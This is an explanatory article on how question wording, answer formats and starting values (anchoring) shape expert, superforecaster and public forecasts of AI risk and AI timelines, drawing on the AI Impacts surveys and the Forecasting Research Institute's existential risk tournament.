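# How question design and starting values shape crowd forecasts of AI risk

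## What can move a crowd forecast besides evidence

A crowd forecast combines many people's forecasts into one number or probability distribution. Much of what journalists and governments quote about the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) is a crowd forecast, such as a 5% chance of human extinction or human-level AI by the middle of the century. New evidence moves these forecasts, as it should, but the wording of the question or a number printed next to the question can move them too.

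In one survey, two questions about when machines will outperform human workers produced forecasts 69 years apart. In October 2023, AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reports that one group of respondents together put a 50% chance on "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI) by 2047. The survey defined HLMI as the point at which unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Another group, randomly chosen from the same pool, dated the "full automation of labor" (FAOL), when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than human workers, to 2116. Both groups answered in the same weeks and read the instruction "Think feasibility, not adoption," but the question and the items around it differed.

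### Three kinds of crowd forecast, and where a number gets in first

A starting value is a number that people see before they answer. The stage at which it enters a crowd forecast depends on how the organisers collect the answers.

Survey organisers put the same questions to a list of people and publish the median (the middle answer) or the mean. The starting value is in the question text, as a baseline figure or an example probability. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) asked experts what share of US work hours generative AI would assist by 2030, and told them that the current share was 2%. The median answer was 18%, nine times that baseline. A later version of the paper that supplied the 2% figure gave a range of 1.6% to 6.6%, and Murphy and colleagues now use its midpoint, 4.1%. Measured against the new baseline, the same answer is a rise of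 a little over fourfold. Nobody knows what the experts would have answered if they had been told 4.1%.

On a forecasting platform such as Metaculus, people post forecasts and revise them over months, and the site combines them. When the site shows the combined forecast, it becomes the starting value for each newcomer. In a prediction market, people trade a contract that pays, say, one dollar if the event happens, and observers read the price as a probability. Someone has to set the opening price, and only experiments can show how much it still affects the price after people have traded.

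The people who process the answers also make choices that affect the forecast. Each respondent to the 2023 survey gave three pairs of a year and a probability. Grace and colleagues fitted a smooth curve to each person's pairs and then averaged the curves. Adamczewski (2024) points out in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that both steps call for judgment. The survey's forecast of 2047 therefore depends partly on how the curves were fitted.

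### Anchoring, and how to measure it

Anchoring is the tendency of answers to shift toward a starting value. *Anchoring, Activation, and the Construction of Values* (Chapman and Johnson, 1999) opens with an example of an obviously irrelevant starting value. College-educated people added 400 to the last three digits of their phone number, read the result as a date, and said whether Attila the Hun's defeat in Europce came before or after it. Then they guessed the actual year, which was 451. People with later starting dates guessed later years.

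Jacowitz and Kahneman (1995) worked out a way to put a size on the effect. A calibration group first estimates some quantity without seeing any number. The researchers take a low and a high value from the spread of those estimates (the 15th and 85th percentiles) and show one or the other to new participants, who say whether the truth is higher or lower and then give their own estimate. The anchoring index is:

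anchoring index = (median answer after the high value − median answer after the low value) ÷ (high value − low value)

An index of 0 means the starting value had no effect, and an index of 1 means the answers moved as much as the starting values did.

In the best-known experiment on anchoring, from 1974, Tversky and Kahneman spun a wheel of fortune in front of people and then asked them what percentage of United Nations members were African countries. The median estimate was 25% when the wheel stopped at 10 and 45% when it stopped at 65. The index is (45 − 25) ÷ (65 − 10) = 20 ÷ 55, or about 0.36.

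Anchoring also affects professionals. Mussweiler, Englich and Strack's *Anchoring effect* describes judges who considered a prosecutor's demand of either 12 or 34 months in the same case. The judges who considered 34 months passed sentences almost 8 months longer, although the "prosecutor" was a computer science student. The difference in sentences was roughly 0.36 times the difference in demands.

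The index is a poor guide for probabilities near zero, where many answers about AI catastrophe lie. Suppose one group sees an example probability of 0.1% and another sees 10%, and their medians come out at 0.2% and 1%. The index is 0.8 ÷ 9.9, or 0.08, which looks negligible even though the second group rates the risk five times as high as the first. Calculating the index with logarithms, so that every tenfold step counts equally, gives about 0.35.

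The older explanation for why an irrelevant number affects people's estimates is that they start from the number and adjust, but stop too soon. Chapman and Johnson favour another explanation, that the number brings to mind whatever fits it. They cite an experiment by Mussweiler and Strack, who asked people whether the mean annual temperature in Germany was above or below 5°C, or above or below 20°C. People asked about 5°C were then quicker to recognise words like "snow", and people asked about 20°C were quicker to recognise words like "sun". Chapman and Johnson's own experiments fit this explanation. Prompting people to think of ways the thing they were judging differed from the anchor reduced the effect, while prompting them to think of similarities did not change it. If this explanation is right, someone who reads "10%" before a question about AI catastrophe would find it easier to think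 of ways for the catastrophe to happen, though none of these experiments was about AI.

The obvious remedies for anchoring do little. According to the essay *Anchoring and Adjustment*, Tversky and Kahneman found that paying people for accuracy did not reduce the effect. In *The Influence of Irrelevant Anchors on the Judgments and Choices of Doctors* (2007), Brewer, Chapman and colleagues found that irrelevant numbers strongly influenced doctors' estimates of risk, and that making the doctors accountable for their judgments did not help. The numbers did not, however, change which treatments the doctors chose. A stated probability can apparently shift without changing what the person would do, which is a reason for caution in reading a survey answer as a settled belief.

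These laboratory experiments all deliberately use uninformative numbers, so that any pull towards them counts as error. But a real starting value may carry information. The 2% baseline came from a research paper, and a platform's combined forecast reflects the reasoning of everyone who has already posted. A sensible forecaster should move towards such numbers to some extent, but it is hard to tell when they have moved too far.

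### Frames, reference classes and lists of answers

A framing effect is a difference in answers caused only by how a question about the same event is presented. *Anchoring and Adjustment* includes an arithmetic example. Students who saw 1 × 2 × 3 × 4 × 5 × 6 × 7 × 8 gave a median estimate of 512, while those who saw the same numbers in descending order gave 2,250. The correct answer is 40,320. Anchoring probably caused the difference, since the students seem to have multiplied the first few numbers and guessed upward from there, but framing effects can have other causes.

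A question may also steer people towards a reference class, the set of past or comparable events from which a forecaster takes a base rate. For example, a typical mammal species lasts about a million years, which gives humanity about a 1 in 10,000 chance of dying out within a century. But the other human species that shared the planet with *Homo sapiens* 100,000 years ago have all died out, which gives an extinction rate of 100% over that period. Neither class fits AI well. A forecaster who has just read about "a new technology" will probably think of different precedents from one who has just read about "a rival intelligence".

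Partition dependence is the tendency to spread probability evenly over whatever answer categories a question offers. A question about the arrival of human-level AI might offer three: before 2030, 2030 to 2050, and after 2050. A respondent with no idea puts a third on each, so "after 2050" gets 33%. If the question writer splits that last category into 2051 to 2100, after 2100, and never, the same respondent puts 20% on each of the five answers, and the three categories that replaced "after 2050" get 60% in total. People who know something about the subject won't divide their probability exactly evenly, but the tendency still pulls their forecasts partway toward an even split.

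### A different event, or the same event shown differently

When two versions of a question get different answers, the gap may arise because they ask about different events, meaning that one could come true without the other. "Human extinction" and "human extinction or permanent disempowerment" are different events, because people could survive without any power over their future. A higher answer to the broader question is not a bias, since the laws of probability require it to be at least as high. "A 2% chance that humanity dies out" and "a 98% chance that it survives" describe the same event, so any gap between the answers is a framing effect.

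Respondents do not always forecast the event that a question defines. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) states that FAOL requires economic deployment as well as capability, but the survey's definition explicitly excluded adoption. If professional analysts can read the term that way, some respondents probably did too, and so gave dates for a later event than the one the survey asked about.

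Researchers test for wording effects with a split-ballot experiment, in which they give randomly chosen parts of one sample different versions of a question and compare the answers. If 500 people see version A and give a median of 5%, and another 500 see version B and give a median of 10%, only wording and chance can account for the gap, and chance rarely produces one that wide in groups of that size. In 2023, AI Impacts added an example about bias in AI models to the description of AI safety research shown to half of its survey respondents, but the addition did not change their views on how much priority the research deserved.

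Comparisons between question wordings are much weaker without random assignment. *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* (Hendrix, 2026) collects five national polls from 2026 in which between 55% and 77% of American adults said that AI was moving too fast or should slow down. Each pollster worded the question differently and drew a separate sample, so the polls can't show how much of the 22-point range comes from the wording.

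Even a clean split-ballot result does not show whether the two versions of the question describe different events or the same event in different ways. The only way to tell is to read them side by side.

### What averaging cannot remove

The case for asking a crowd is that averaging cancels individual mistakes, because some people guess too high and others too low. This works only for mistakes that differ from person to person.

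Each person's answer can be written as *m* + *q* + *e*, where *m* is the average answer the crowd would give to a perfectly neutral question, *q* is the amount this question shifts everyone's answer, and *e* is the person's own error. If the individual errors are independent and have a typical size of 20 percentage points, the error left in the average of 100 people is about 20 ÷ √100, or 2 points. With 10,000 people it is 0.2 points. But a *q* of 5 points stays at 5 points however many people answer. The median also shifts by *q*, because every answer does.

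Published margins of error do not include *q*. Grace and colleagues' confidence interval was narrower in 2023 than in 2022, which they attribute to the larger sample and not to researchers converging on a view. The interval describes how well the survey captured the average answer to those questions.

No question is neutral, so nobody can observe *q* directly. A split-ballot experiment measures only the difference in *q* between two versions of a question. Pooling several versions, as AI Impacts does, gives a figure somewhere between them, which is an improvement only if the versions err in opposite directions.

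### Why questions about AI risk are exposed

Chapman and Johnson argue that when people are asked for a belief, they often construct one on the spot from whatever the question brings to mind, rather than recalling one they already hold. Many AI researchers probably do this when asked about extinction. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its survey, only 10.3% of respondents called the social impact of smarter-than-human machines a particular interest of theirs, and the whole questionnaire took about 15 minutes.

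The probabilities are also small and disputed. Grace and colleagues cite a 2022 tournament in which superforecasters, people with top accuracy records in earlier forecasting tournaments, gave a median chance of 0.38% that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. The AI experts gave 3%. For someone who answers in whole percentages, the lowest answer above zero is 1%, more than twice the superforecasters' estimate.

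Lack of feedback can also affect forecasts. Superforecasters earned their records mostly on questions that resolved within two years. Some AI questions resolve quickly enough for forecasters to learn from the results. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the median expert's prediction that by the end of 2026 the best AI model would complete, with 80% success, software tasks that take a human expert 3.4 hours. Before the survey closed, the evaluation group METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes. Forecasters can't get this kind of feedback on human extinction by 2100, because if it happens no one will be left to score the forecasts, and if it doesn't, almost all of today's forecasters will be dead by the time the question resolves.

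### Three series of forecasts

Most of the evidence on how question design affects forecasts of AI risk comes from three projects.

Katja Grace of AI Impacts has led the Expert Survey on Progress in AI four times, in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. According to AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), the organisers wrote to everyone they could reach who had published at six leading venues, offered $50, and received 2,778 responses from 18,459 working addresses (15%). As of early December 2026, the 2023 results appear to be the latest published, although AI Impacts described the 2024 results as "coming soon" in October 2025.

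The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022, with 80 experts and 89 superforecasters. Participants forecast threats to humanity, including AI, first alone and then in teams, where they debated one another's forecasts before revising their own. From the team stage onward, each participant's starting values included other people's forecasts.

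The same institute launched the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel in June 2025 and plans to run it through 2028. Each month it sends forecasting questions to a panel that began with 339 experts from universities, industry and policy. It also sends them to about 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public. Murphy and colleagues found that the median expert spent 44 minutes on each of the first three surveys, far longer than AI Impacts' respondents spent on theirs.

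## Extinction risk asked as a percentage and as "1 in X"

During the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute also put some of the tournament's questions to a public sample of 912 college graduates, recruited through the paid survey website Prolific. They came largely from the UK and the US, according to Williams, who wrote up part of the tournament for the institute. They answered in percentages, and the median respondent gave a 5% chance that humanity would be extinct by 2100 and a 2% chance that AI would have caused its extinction by then.

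The institute then asked the same people again, using a different form. It began with ten examples of events whose chances are known, all written as odds, including a flipped coin landing on tails (1 in 2), dying from lightning in one's lifetime (1 in 300,000) and a random newborn becoming US president (1 in 10,000,000). Respondents then estimated the chance of each risk by filling in the X in "1-in-X". This time the median chance of extinction by 2100 was 1 in 15 million, and for extinction caused by AI it was 1 in 30 million. Estimates of a catastrophe that kills at least a tenth of the world's population were also much lower.

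To compare the two formats, divide the first median by the second:

- Extinction from any cause: 0.05 ÷ (1 ÷ 15,000,000) = 0.05 × 15,000,000 = 750,000
- Extinction caused by AI: 0.02 ÷ (1 ÷ 30,000,000) = 0.02 × 30,000,000 = 600,000

The percentage and "1 in X" forms asked about the same event, but the resulting estimates, 5% and 1 in 15 million, differ by a factor of about 750,000. In a world of 8 billion people, the first amounts to 400 million expected deaths and the second to about 530. A government that weighs costs against benefits would spend large sums to remove the larger risk and almost nothing on the smaller one.

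Changing the question format affected the ratio of AI risk to total extinction risk much less than it affected the estimates themselves. The median for AI was 40% of the total in the percentage survey and 50% in the follow-up. Respondents seem to have had a fairly stable idea of how AI compares with all the dangers together, but hardly any idea of how large the total risk is.

### Which change moved the answers

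The answer format and the list of examples changed together. Grace and colleagues cite the result as a reason for caution about forecasts like their own, and they link the lower estimates to the example odds. The examples may well be responsible, but the survey can't show it, because everyone who saw them also answered in the "1 in X" format.

The institute gave the new form to people who had already answered the question, rather than to a new, randomly chosen group. People who see the same question again, now below a list of very unlikely events, may reasonably conclude that their first answer was too high. Some of the drop could come from that hint alone.

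Readers of the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, the post that introduced the tournament report, disagreed about whether the odds format or the low-probability examples mattered more. One expected the many examples to have the larger effect and offered a small bet on it. Another thought the odds format would be enough, because people see odds used for lotteries and percentages used for elections. The same reader said that a 0.1% chance of extinction feels low while a 1 in 1,000 chance feels high.

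One of them proposed a test with two groups. The first would see rare events written as percentages, such as lightning at 0.0003% and a newborn becoming president at 0.00001%. The second would see odds, but only for fairly common events, such as a die landing on five (1 in 6) or dying in a car accident (1 in 100). If the examples cause the drop, the first group should give the lower answers. If the odds format causes it, the second group should.

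A two-by-two experiment would go further and measure how much each change contributes. Researchers would take new respondents and assign them at random to four groups:

| | No examples | Examples of rare events |
|---|---|---|
| Answer as a percentage | Median 5% in the institute's survey | Not tried |
| Answer as "1 in X" | Not tried | Median 1 in 15 million in the follow-up |

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the "1 in X" group without examples gave a median of 1 in 2,000, and the percentage group with examples gave 0.01%. Then the format alone would lower the median 100-fold and the examples alone would lower it 500-fold. If the two effects multiplied, the median of the group with both would be 50,000 times lower than that of the group with neither. The actual gap in the institute's results was 750,000-fold, so the remaining factor of 15 would come from the format and examples interacting,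 or from asking the same people twice.

The experiment would need few participants because the effect is so large. Even if individual answers typically differ from the average by two orders of magnitude, the error in the average logarithm for a group of 200 people is about 2 ÷ √200, or 0.14 orders of magnitude. That is small enough to split a gap of nearly six orders of magnitude into its parts. Nobody appears to have published results for all four groups.

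The institute has tried something close to one part of it. In Rodriguez and Harris's interview, *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (2024), Karger, the institute's research director, describes a later round in which the researchers kept the examples but removed the lowest ones. Several respondents then chose the lowest number still on the list. This suggests that the examples matter for at least some people. Karger gave no median for that round, so it is unclear how much of the 750,000 the examples account for.

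### Why format and examples could matter this much

On a percentage scale, any answer between 0 and 1% needs a decimal point. Partly for that reason, *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023) recommends expected frequencies, such as "1 in 1,000 people", over percentages for chances below 1%. People also tend to avoid the ends of a probability scale. *Recalibrating probabilistic forecasts to improve their accuracy* describes one cause, which psychologists call an end-of-scale effect. Someone whose real belief is close to zero has much more room to err upwards than downwards, so mistakes push the answers towards the middle.

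Karger gives the example of Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission. When a journalist asked her for the probability that AI would cause human extinction, she said she had to be an optimist and put it at about 15%. Khan seems to have used 15% to mean "unlikely".

The percentage scale has only a limited influence on answers, however. By one analysis of the tournament data, the same public respondents gave a median of only 0.001% on that scale for extinction caused by AI by 2030. People can type small percentages when they feel sure that the answer is practically zero. For 2100, when the danger seems remote but real, they may settle on 1% or 2% because anything smaller would seem to deny the risk.

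The "1 in X" format has a different bias. People generally perceive a chance as less likely or less risky when it is written as a percentage than as a frequency, so "5%" sounds milder than "1 in 20". A respondent who wants to express a certain degree of worry would therefore choose a smaller probability in the "1 in X" format. X also has no upper limit, and typing one more zero makes the risk ten times smaller.

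The examples can work as starting values, as in the earlier anchoring experiments, and they also suggest a reference class. Lightning deaths and presidential births are rare events that happen at a steady rate to a few people in a large population. A respondent who has just read about them may start to think of extinction as the same kind of event. Examples from biology would suggest a different class. Including the mammal base rate of 1 in 10,000 would probably have raised the answers, though nobody has tried this.

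Karger sees two possible explanations for why people chose the lowest number on the list. They may be badly miscalibrated, or they may only mean that the risk is very low. In the second case, their answer is a rank, "at the bottom of your list", and its numerical value depends on the lowest number the question writer offered.

People also have little practice with tiny numbers. Karger thinks many people who state a low probability don't know the difference between 2% and 1 in 300,000. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022), written before the tournament results came out, cites research going back to 1979 which found that people mostly ignore very small probabilities but give them too much weight once a question draws attention to them. Asking people about extinction may therefore inflate their estimates of it.

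Examples can also raise answers. During the interview, Karger asked Rodriguez for the chance that someone in the US would die from a bee or wasp sting, and Rodriguez guessed less than 1 in a million. Karger then said that the figure for lightning was about 1 in 300,000. Rodriguez reasoned that stings were probably the more common cause of death and moved to 1 in 70,000. Karger put the right answer at around 1 in 50,000. This is a single case, but it shows why Karger suspects that examples help, because the known figure gave Rodriguez something to reason from.

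### Is the lower number the better one?

There are also good reasons to doubt that the examples corrected a mistake and that the public's considered view is 1 in 15 million. If the risk stayed constant, a chance of 1 in 15 million over 78 years would give humanity an expected future of more than a billion years. The mammal base rate for a century is about 1,500 times higher, and it doesn't include nuclear weapons, engineered diseases or AI.

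Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, give a more general reason for suspicion. When an expert calculates a tiny probability, the result holds only if the argument behind it is sound. The full probability has two parts:

P(extinction) = P(extinction if the reasoning is sound) × P(sound) + P(extinction if the reasoning is flawed) × P(flawed)

Someone whose reasoning leads to an extinction risk of 1 in 15 million might allow a 1 in 1,000 chance that the reasoning is wrong, and put the risk at 1% if it is. The possibility of flawed reasoning then adds 0.001 × 0.01, or 1 in 100,000, to the total risk. That is 150 times the original estimate, so the original estimate barely affects the total. To keep a total of 1 in 15 million, the person would have to be almost perfectly certain of an argument about the next eight decades.

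So neither median is a good measure of what the respondents believed. The percentage format probably raised some answers above people's real views, and the follow-up probably lowered some below them. Many respondents may not have had a numerical view.

### What the experts and superforecasters said

The tournament's own participants answered in percentages. Their medians were close to the public's first set of answers:

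| By 2100 | Experts | Superforecasters | Public, as a percentage | Public, as "1 in X" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction from any cause | 6% | 1% | 5% | 1 in 15 million |
| Extinction caused by AI | 3% | 0.38% | 2% | 1 in 30 million |

For a catastrophe that kills at least a tenth of the world's population, the median forecast was 20% among experts and 9% among superforecasters. The two groups differed by a factor of about two on catastrophe, six on extinction and eight on extinction caused by AI.

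The final medians come after months of debate. Before it, AI experts had privately given a median of 6% for extinction caused by AI, and superforecasters 0.5%. The gap between the groups shrank by more than half in percentage points, from 5.5 to 2.6, but as a ratio it went from 12 to 8, which Karger regards as barely any convergence. Dropouts may explain some of the change, since about half of the experts left, compared with about a fifth of the superforecasters.

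Individual forecasts varied enormously around the medians. Grilo (2024), in *Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions*, expressed each forecast of extinction caused by AI as a risk per year. Converted back to the risk by 2100, the 5th percentile is about 1 in a million and the 95th is about 37%. The lowest answer above zero was around 1 in 100 billion, and the highest was around 92%. Most of the very small numbers came from superforecasters, while 27 of the 29 AI experts gave answers between roughly 1 in 1,000 and near certainty.

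Seven of the 163 forecasts for AI were exactly zero, six of them from superforecasters. For extinction from any cause, five of the 157 forecasts were zero, all from superforecasters. Grilo calls such answers unreasonable, since nobody can be infinitely confident that humanity will survive, and supposes that the forecasters meant "astronomically low". The answer format probably contributes. Someone who finds 0.00001% awkward to write can round it down to 0%, but in the "1 in X" format they would have to give a nonzero probability, perhaps 1 in a billion, because no value of X makes the fraction zero. Either answer has the same effect on the median, which depends only on how many forecasts are above and below it. But zero has no logarithm, so Grilo had to leave the zeros out of any average of logarithms.

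One could give more trust to the participants who best predicted one another's forecasts, a task the institute had set them. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) compares the best and worst at this task. Among superforecasters, the best fifth put total extinction risk at 0.4% and the worst fifth at 7%. Among experts, the figures were 1.1% and 32%. The paper interprets this to mean that the people who best understand the opposing arguments lean towards lower risk. But people often assume that others think as they do, which would make anyone with an extreme forecast bad at predicting the group, whatever the merits of that forecast.

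The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* found no correlation between participants' accuracy on the short-term questions that had come due and their beliefs about existential risk, so a record of accuracy doesn't settle the matter either.

### Would experts move as well?

Nobody has yet published a "1 in X" version of the survey for experts or superforecasters. Karger said in the 2024 interview that the institute had not tried it and might do so later.

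There is a reasonable case that the tournament's experts and superforecasters would move less than the public did. An employee of the institute, commenting in a personal capacity under its announcement, was surprised by the size of the public effect. The employee argued that most of the experts already held views on these risks, which left less room for the format to shape their answers, and that superforecasters handle probabilities more fluently than most educated people. The experts' backgrounds support the point about existing views. About 44% of them had spent more than 200 hours in the previous year working directly on existential risk. About 42% had attended a meetup of effective altruism, a movement in which AI extinction is a common concern, against 9% of superforecasters. The experts' views were also hard to shift by argument. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*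 (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that four months of discussion did not materially change either side's views, although participants had incentives to share their best arguments.

Another commenter replied that "less" could still be a great deal. A drop of less than nearly six factors of ten might mean three for superforecasters and four for experts, which would be consistent with everything the employee had said. Three factors of ten would take the superforecasters' 0.38% for AI to about 1 in 260,000, and four would take the experts' 3% to about 1 in 330,000. The best-known disagreement of the tournament would then nearly disappear, at a level of risk that few people would worry about. These shifts are hypothetical, and the true ones may be far smaller, but no measurement rules them out.

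People's resistance to argument is also weak evidence that question format won't affect their answers. A person can stay convinced through months of debate that a risk is serious, or that it is far-fetched, and still have only a loose idea of what number matches that belief. In the earlier anchoring experiments, irrelevant numbers swayed doctors' estimates of risk even though the doctors knew their subject.

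Starting values can also shape settled views. The background material the institute gave participants for the AI question included seven earlier forecasts and survey results. Four were exactly 5%, and the others were 1 in 10, "0 to 10%" and 0.05%, so even participants who rejected these figures had them at hand when choosing a number. One participant, who had put the risk at 22%, suspected that many people treated the estimates of about 10% from the philosopher Toby Ord and others as the pessimists' position and did not want to seem more extreme. Karger recalls an expert who based a forecast on Ord's book, and a superforecaster who replied that this was one philosopher's opinion and not evidence.

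A superforecaster's record is weak evidence of skill with tiny probabilities. The tournaments that identified superforecasters used the Brier score, which in one common version is 2 × (1 − *f*)², where *f* is the probability that the forecaster gave to what actually happened. Zero is a perfect score and 2 is the worst. If AI does not cause extinction, a forecast of 2% scores 0.0008 and a forecast of 1 in 30 million scores practically zero. If it does, they score 1.92 and 2.00. A forecaster could therefore confuse the two for an entire career with almost no effect on their average score. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock proposed a logarithmic score for existential risks partly because it separates such forecasts. If the event happens, the 2% forecast scores −3.9 and the 1 in 30 million forecast scores −17.2.

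Some evidence suggests that scales affect people who forecast on platforms as well as people who answer surveys. In *Assessing Human Judgment Forecasts in the Rapid Spread of the Mpox Outbreak* (2024), crowd forecasts on an ordinary scale tended to narrow around one value as the deadline approached, while those on a logarithmic scale stayed wide enough to include near-impossible outcomes. The researchers think the scale was the most likely cause and that the wide forecasts may not have been what people intended. The questions also differed in other ways, so this evidence is only suggestive.

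### Testing formats where the answer is known

After the tournament (the XPT), the institute began a separate line of research on low probabilities. Morris (2023), in *Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)*, describes a plan to have good forecasters judge very unlikely events and to check whether their judgments contradicted one another. The forecasters would also work in simulated worlds, where the researchers know the true probability. One method being tested was to give people a comparison value, such as the risk of a lightning strike, and ask whether their own estimate was higher or lower. Morris adds that if forecasters can't tell 0.001% from 0.000001%, some advocates of precaution would have governments treat every forecast of 0.000001% as if it were a thousand times larger.

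By September 2024, an experiment led by Pavel Atanasov was comparing ways of asking about rare events whose frequency the researchers can look up, such as deaths from lightning or falling fridges. After a few hundred people had made forecasts, some ways of asking were producing more accurate answers than others. Karger did not say which ones and was not sure the result would hold up.

Even if one format clearly worked best for questions about lightning deaths, it might not work best for extinction caused by AI, which has no base rate. Karger hopes to test formats on progressively more uncertain questions, such as the chance that a random person will die from lightning in 50 years' time, when today's base rate still helps but technology may have changed the risk. A format that kept its advantage as the questions grew more uncertain would be a better candidate for asking about extinction than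 either of the two that the public saw.

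## Asking for a year or asking for a probability

AI Impacts' Expert Survey on Progress in AI tested answer format more cleanly than the "1 in X" follow-up did. It randomly assigned each respondent one of two formats and used that format throughout the questionnaire for every question about when AI would reach a milestone.

Half of the respondents answered fixed-years questions, estimating the probability that the event would happen by each of several future years. The AI Impacts (2022) questionnaire asked "How likely is it that HLMI exists" and left blanks for 10, 20 and 40 years ahead. The other half answered fixed-probabilities questions, estimating how many years it would take for the probability to reach 10%, 50% and 90%.

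Both formats ask about the same event. Anyone with a coherent view of when HLMI will arrive has, in effect, a curve *F*(*t*), the probability that it arrives within *t* years. Respondents estimate *F*(*t*) for a given *t* in the fixed-years format and estimate *t* for a given probability in the fixed-probabilities format. Someone who sees an even chance of HLMI within 20 years should answer "50%" when given 20 years and "20 years" when given 50%.

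In the 2023 survey, Grace and colleagues found that the combined forecast of the 875 people asked for years reached a 50% chance of HLMI in 17 years, compared with 34 years for the 837 people asked for probabilities. The groups asked for probabilities also gave later forecasts in 2016 and 2022.

AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016) reports the pattern for HLMI and for most of the tasks and occupations in the questionnaire. The pattern had already appeared when AI Impacts tried the questions on workers from Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small online jobs for pay, so it does not depend on knowing about AI.

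*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2018) used the 2016 survey to relate the logarithm of each respondent's median forecast to the question format and the respondent's background. Being asked for years had a coefficient of −0.34, which means a forecast about 29% shorter (*e*^−0.34 ≈ 0.71). This estimate was barely significant at the 5% level (*p* = 0.044). Having studied in North America rather than Asia made a much bigger difference, nearly tripling the forecast.

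### The answers people typed

The 17 and 34 years come from fitted and averaged curves. The typed answers show the conflict more directly. Adamczewski tabulated them for 2023, and the medians fit on one time scale:

| Years from 2023 | Median view of people asked for years | Median view of people asked for probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10% | |
| 10 | | 10% |
| 20 | 50% | 30% |
| 40 | | 50% |
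| 50 | 90% | |

Strictly, only the 20-year row contains a contradiction. At least half of the people asked for years expected a 50% chance of HLMI within 20 years, while at least half of those asked for probabilities put that chance at 30% or less. The two groups were random halves of one sample, so their answers should not differ by that much.

The other rows could lie on a single curve, but it would have an odd shape. It would stay at 10% from year 5 to year 10, be at only 50% in year 40, and then climb to 90% by year 50. A straight line between the answers of the people asked for years gives about 23% at 10 years and 77% at 40 years, while the people asked for probabilities gave 10% and 50%.

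The 2016 answers show the same mismatch at a later date. People asked for a number of years put a 50% chance of HLMI 40 years away, while people asked for the probability of HLMI within 40 years gave a median of 30%. By 2023 both groups expected HLMI sooner, but their answers for the same date still differed by 20 percentage points.

The two question formats also produce different forecasts for narrower milestones. In 2023, 85% of the people asked for a year gave 2043 or earlier as the year by which there would be a 50% chance that machines could do a retail salesperson's job. Half of the people asked for a probability put the chance by 2043 at 50% or less.

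The question format shifted the middle of the forecasts, but forecasts varied even more within each group. For HLMI within 20 years, the 15th percentile of the typed probabilities was 4% and the 85th was 75%.

### From three points to 2047

Grace and colleagues processed these answers in several steps to produce the published forecast of 2047. They first cleaned the data by removing answers in which the probability fell as the date moved further away. This is impossible, since a milestone reached by 2033 has also been reached by 2043. About 200 of some 2,750 people had given at least one such answer. The researchers also converted answers given as calendar years, such as 2033, into numbers of years, and recorded "never" as 100 million years.

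They then fitted a gamma curve to each person's three points. This is a smooth curve that starts at zero and rises towards 100%, and two parameters, a shape *k* and a scale *θ*, determine it:

*F*(*t*) = (1 ÷ Γ(*k*)) × ∫ *x*^(*k*−1) *e*^(−*x*) d*x*, with the integral running from 0 to *t* ÷ *θ*

Here Γ(*k*) is the constant that makes the curve level off at 100%. For each respondent, the computer searches for the *k* and *θ* that minimize the sum of the squared gaps between the curve and the three probabilities they typed.

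If a respondent entered the median years of 5, 20 and 50, a gamma curve with *k* = 1.5 and *θ* = 17 would fit the answers very closely, giving probabilities of 10%, 50% and 88% at those dates. If another respondent entered the median probabilities of 10%, 30% and 50%, no gamma curve would pass through all three points. The nearest one gives roughly 13%, 27% and 51% and reaches 50% after about 39 years.

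The researchers then average everyone's curves by taking the mean probability for each future year. The averaged curve reaches 50% earlier than the typical answer does, because a minority with very high probabilities pulls up the mean. Among people asked for probabilities, the mean answer was 34.7% at 20 years and 54.6% at 40 years, against medians of 30% and 50%. A straight line between the two means crosses 50% after about 35 years, close to the published 34.

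Finally, the researchers combine the two formats with equal weight. If *w* is the weight on people asked for years, the published curve is

*F*(*t*) = *w* × *F*<sub>years</sub>(*t*) + (1 − *w*) × *F*<sub>probabilities</sub>(*t*)

and *w* is one half. The 50% point then lies 24 years ahead, in 2047. If the survey had asked only for years, the headline would have been 2040, and if it had asked only for probabilities, 2057. By interpolation, a weight of three quarters on the people asked for years gives about 2043, and a weight of one quarter gives a date in the early 2050s.

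In the preprint of the 2023 results, Grace and colleagues say they do not know which format is more accurate. Equal weights are a sensible default then, but they are not based on evidence that the truth lies halfway between the two groups. The milestones that AI has reached since the survey offer a partial check.

The 17-year range from 2040 to 2057 is wider than the 13-year move in the combined forecast between 2022 and 2023. That move is still real, because both surveys used both formats, and the 50% point also came closer when only the people asked for years are counted. Even the later 2023 figure, 34 years, is shorter than the combined 2022 figure of 37 years.

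### What other ways of processing would change

The choice of curve matters little, but Adamczewski found extremely poor fits for more than 15% of the answers he examined. One respondent gave a 90% chance of a milestone within 150 years, but the fitted curve gave 99.98%, which multiplied the odds 777-fold. The fitting procedure minimizes the squared gaps between the curve and the answers, so it treats a five-point miss near 99% as no worse than one near 50%. As a result, it often matches two points exactly and ignores the one at 10% or 90%.

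Adamczewski tried a scoring rule that penalizes such misses, other standard curves, and a flexible curve that passes through all three points. None of these changed the average much, apparently because most of the original fits were acceptable.

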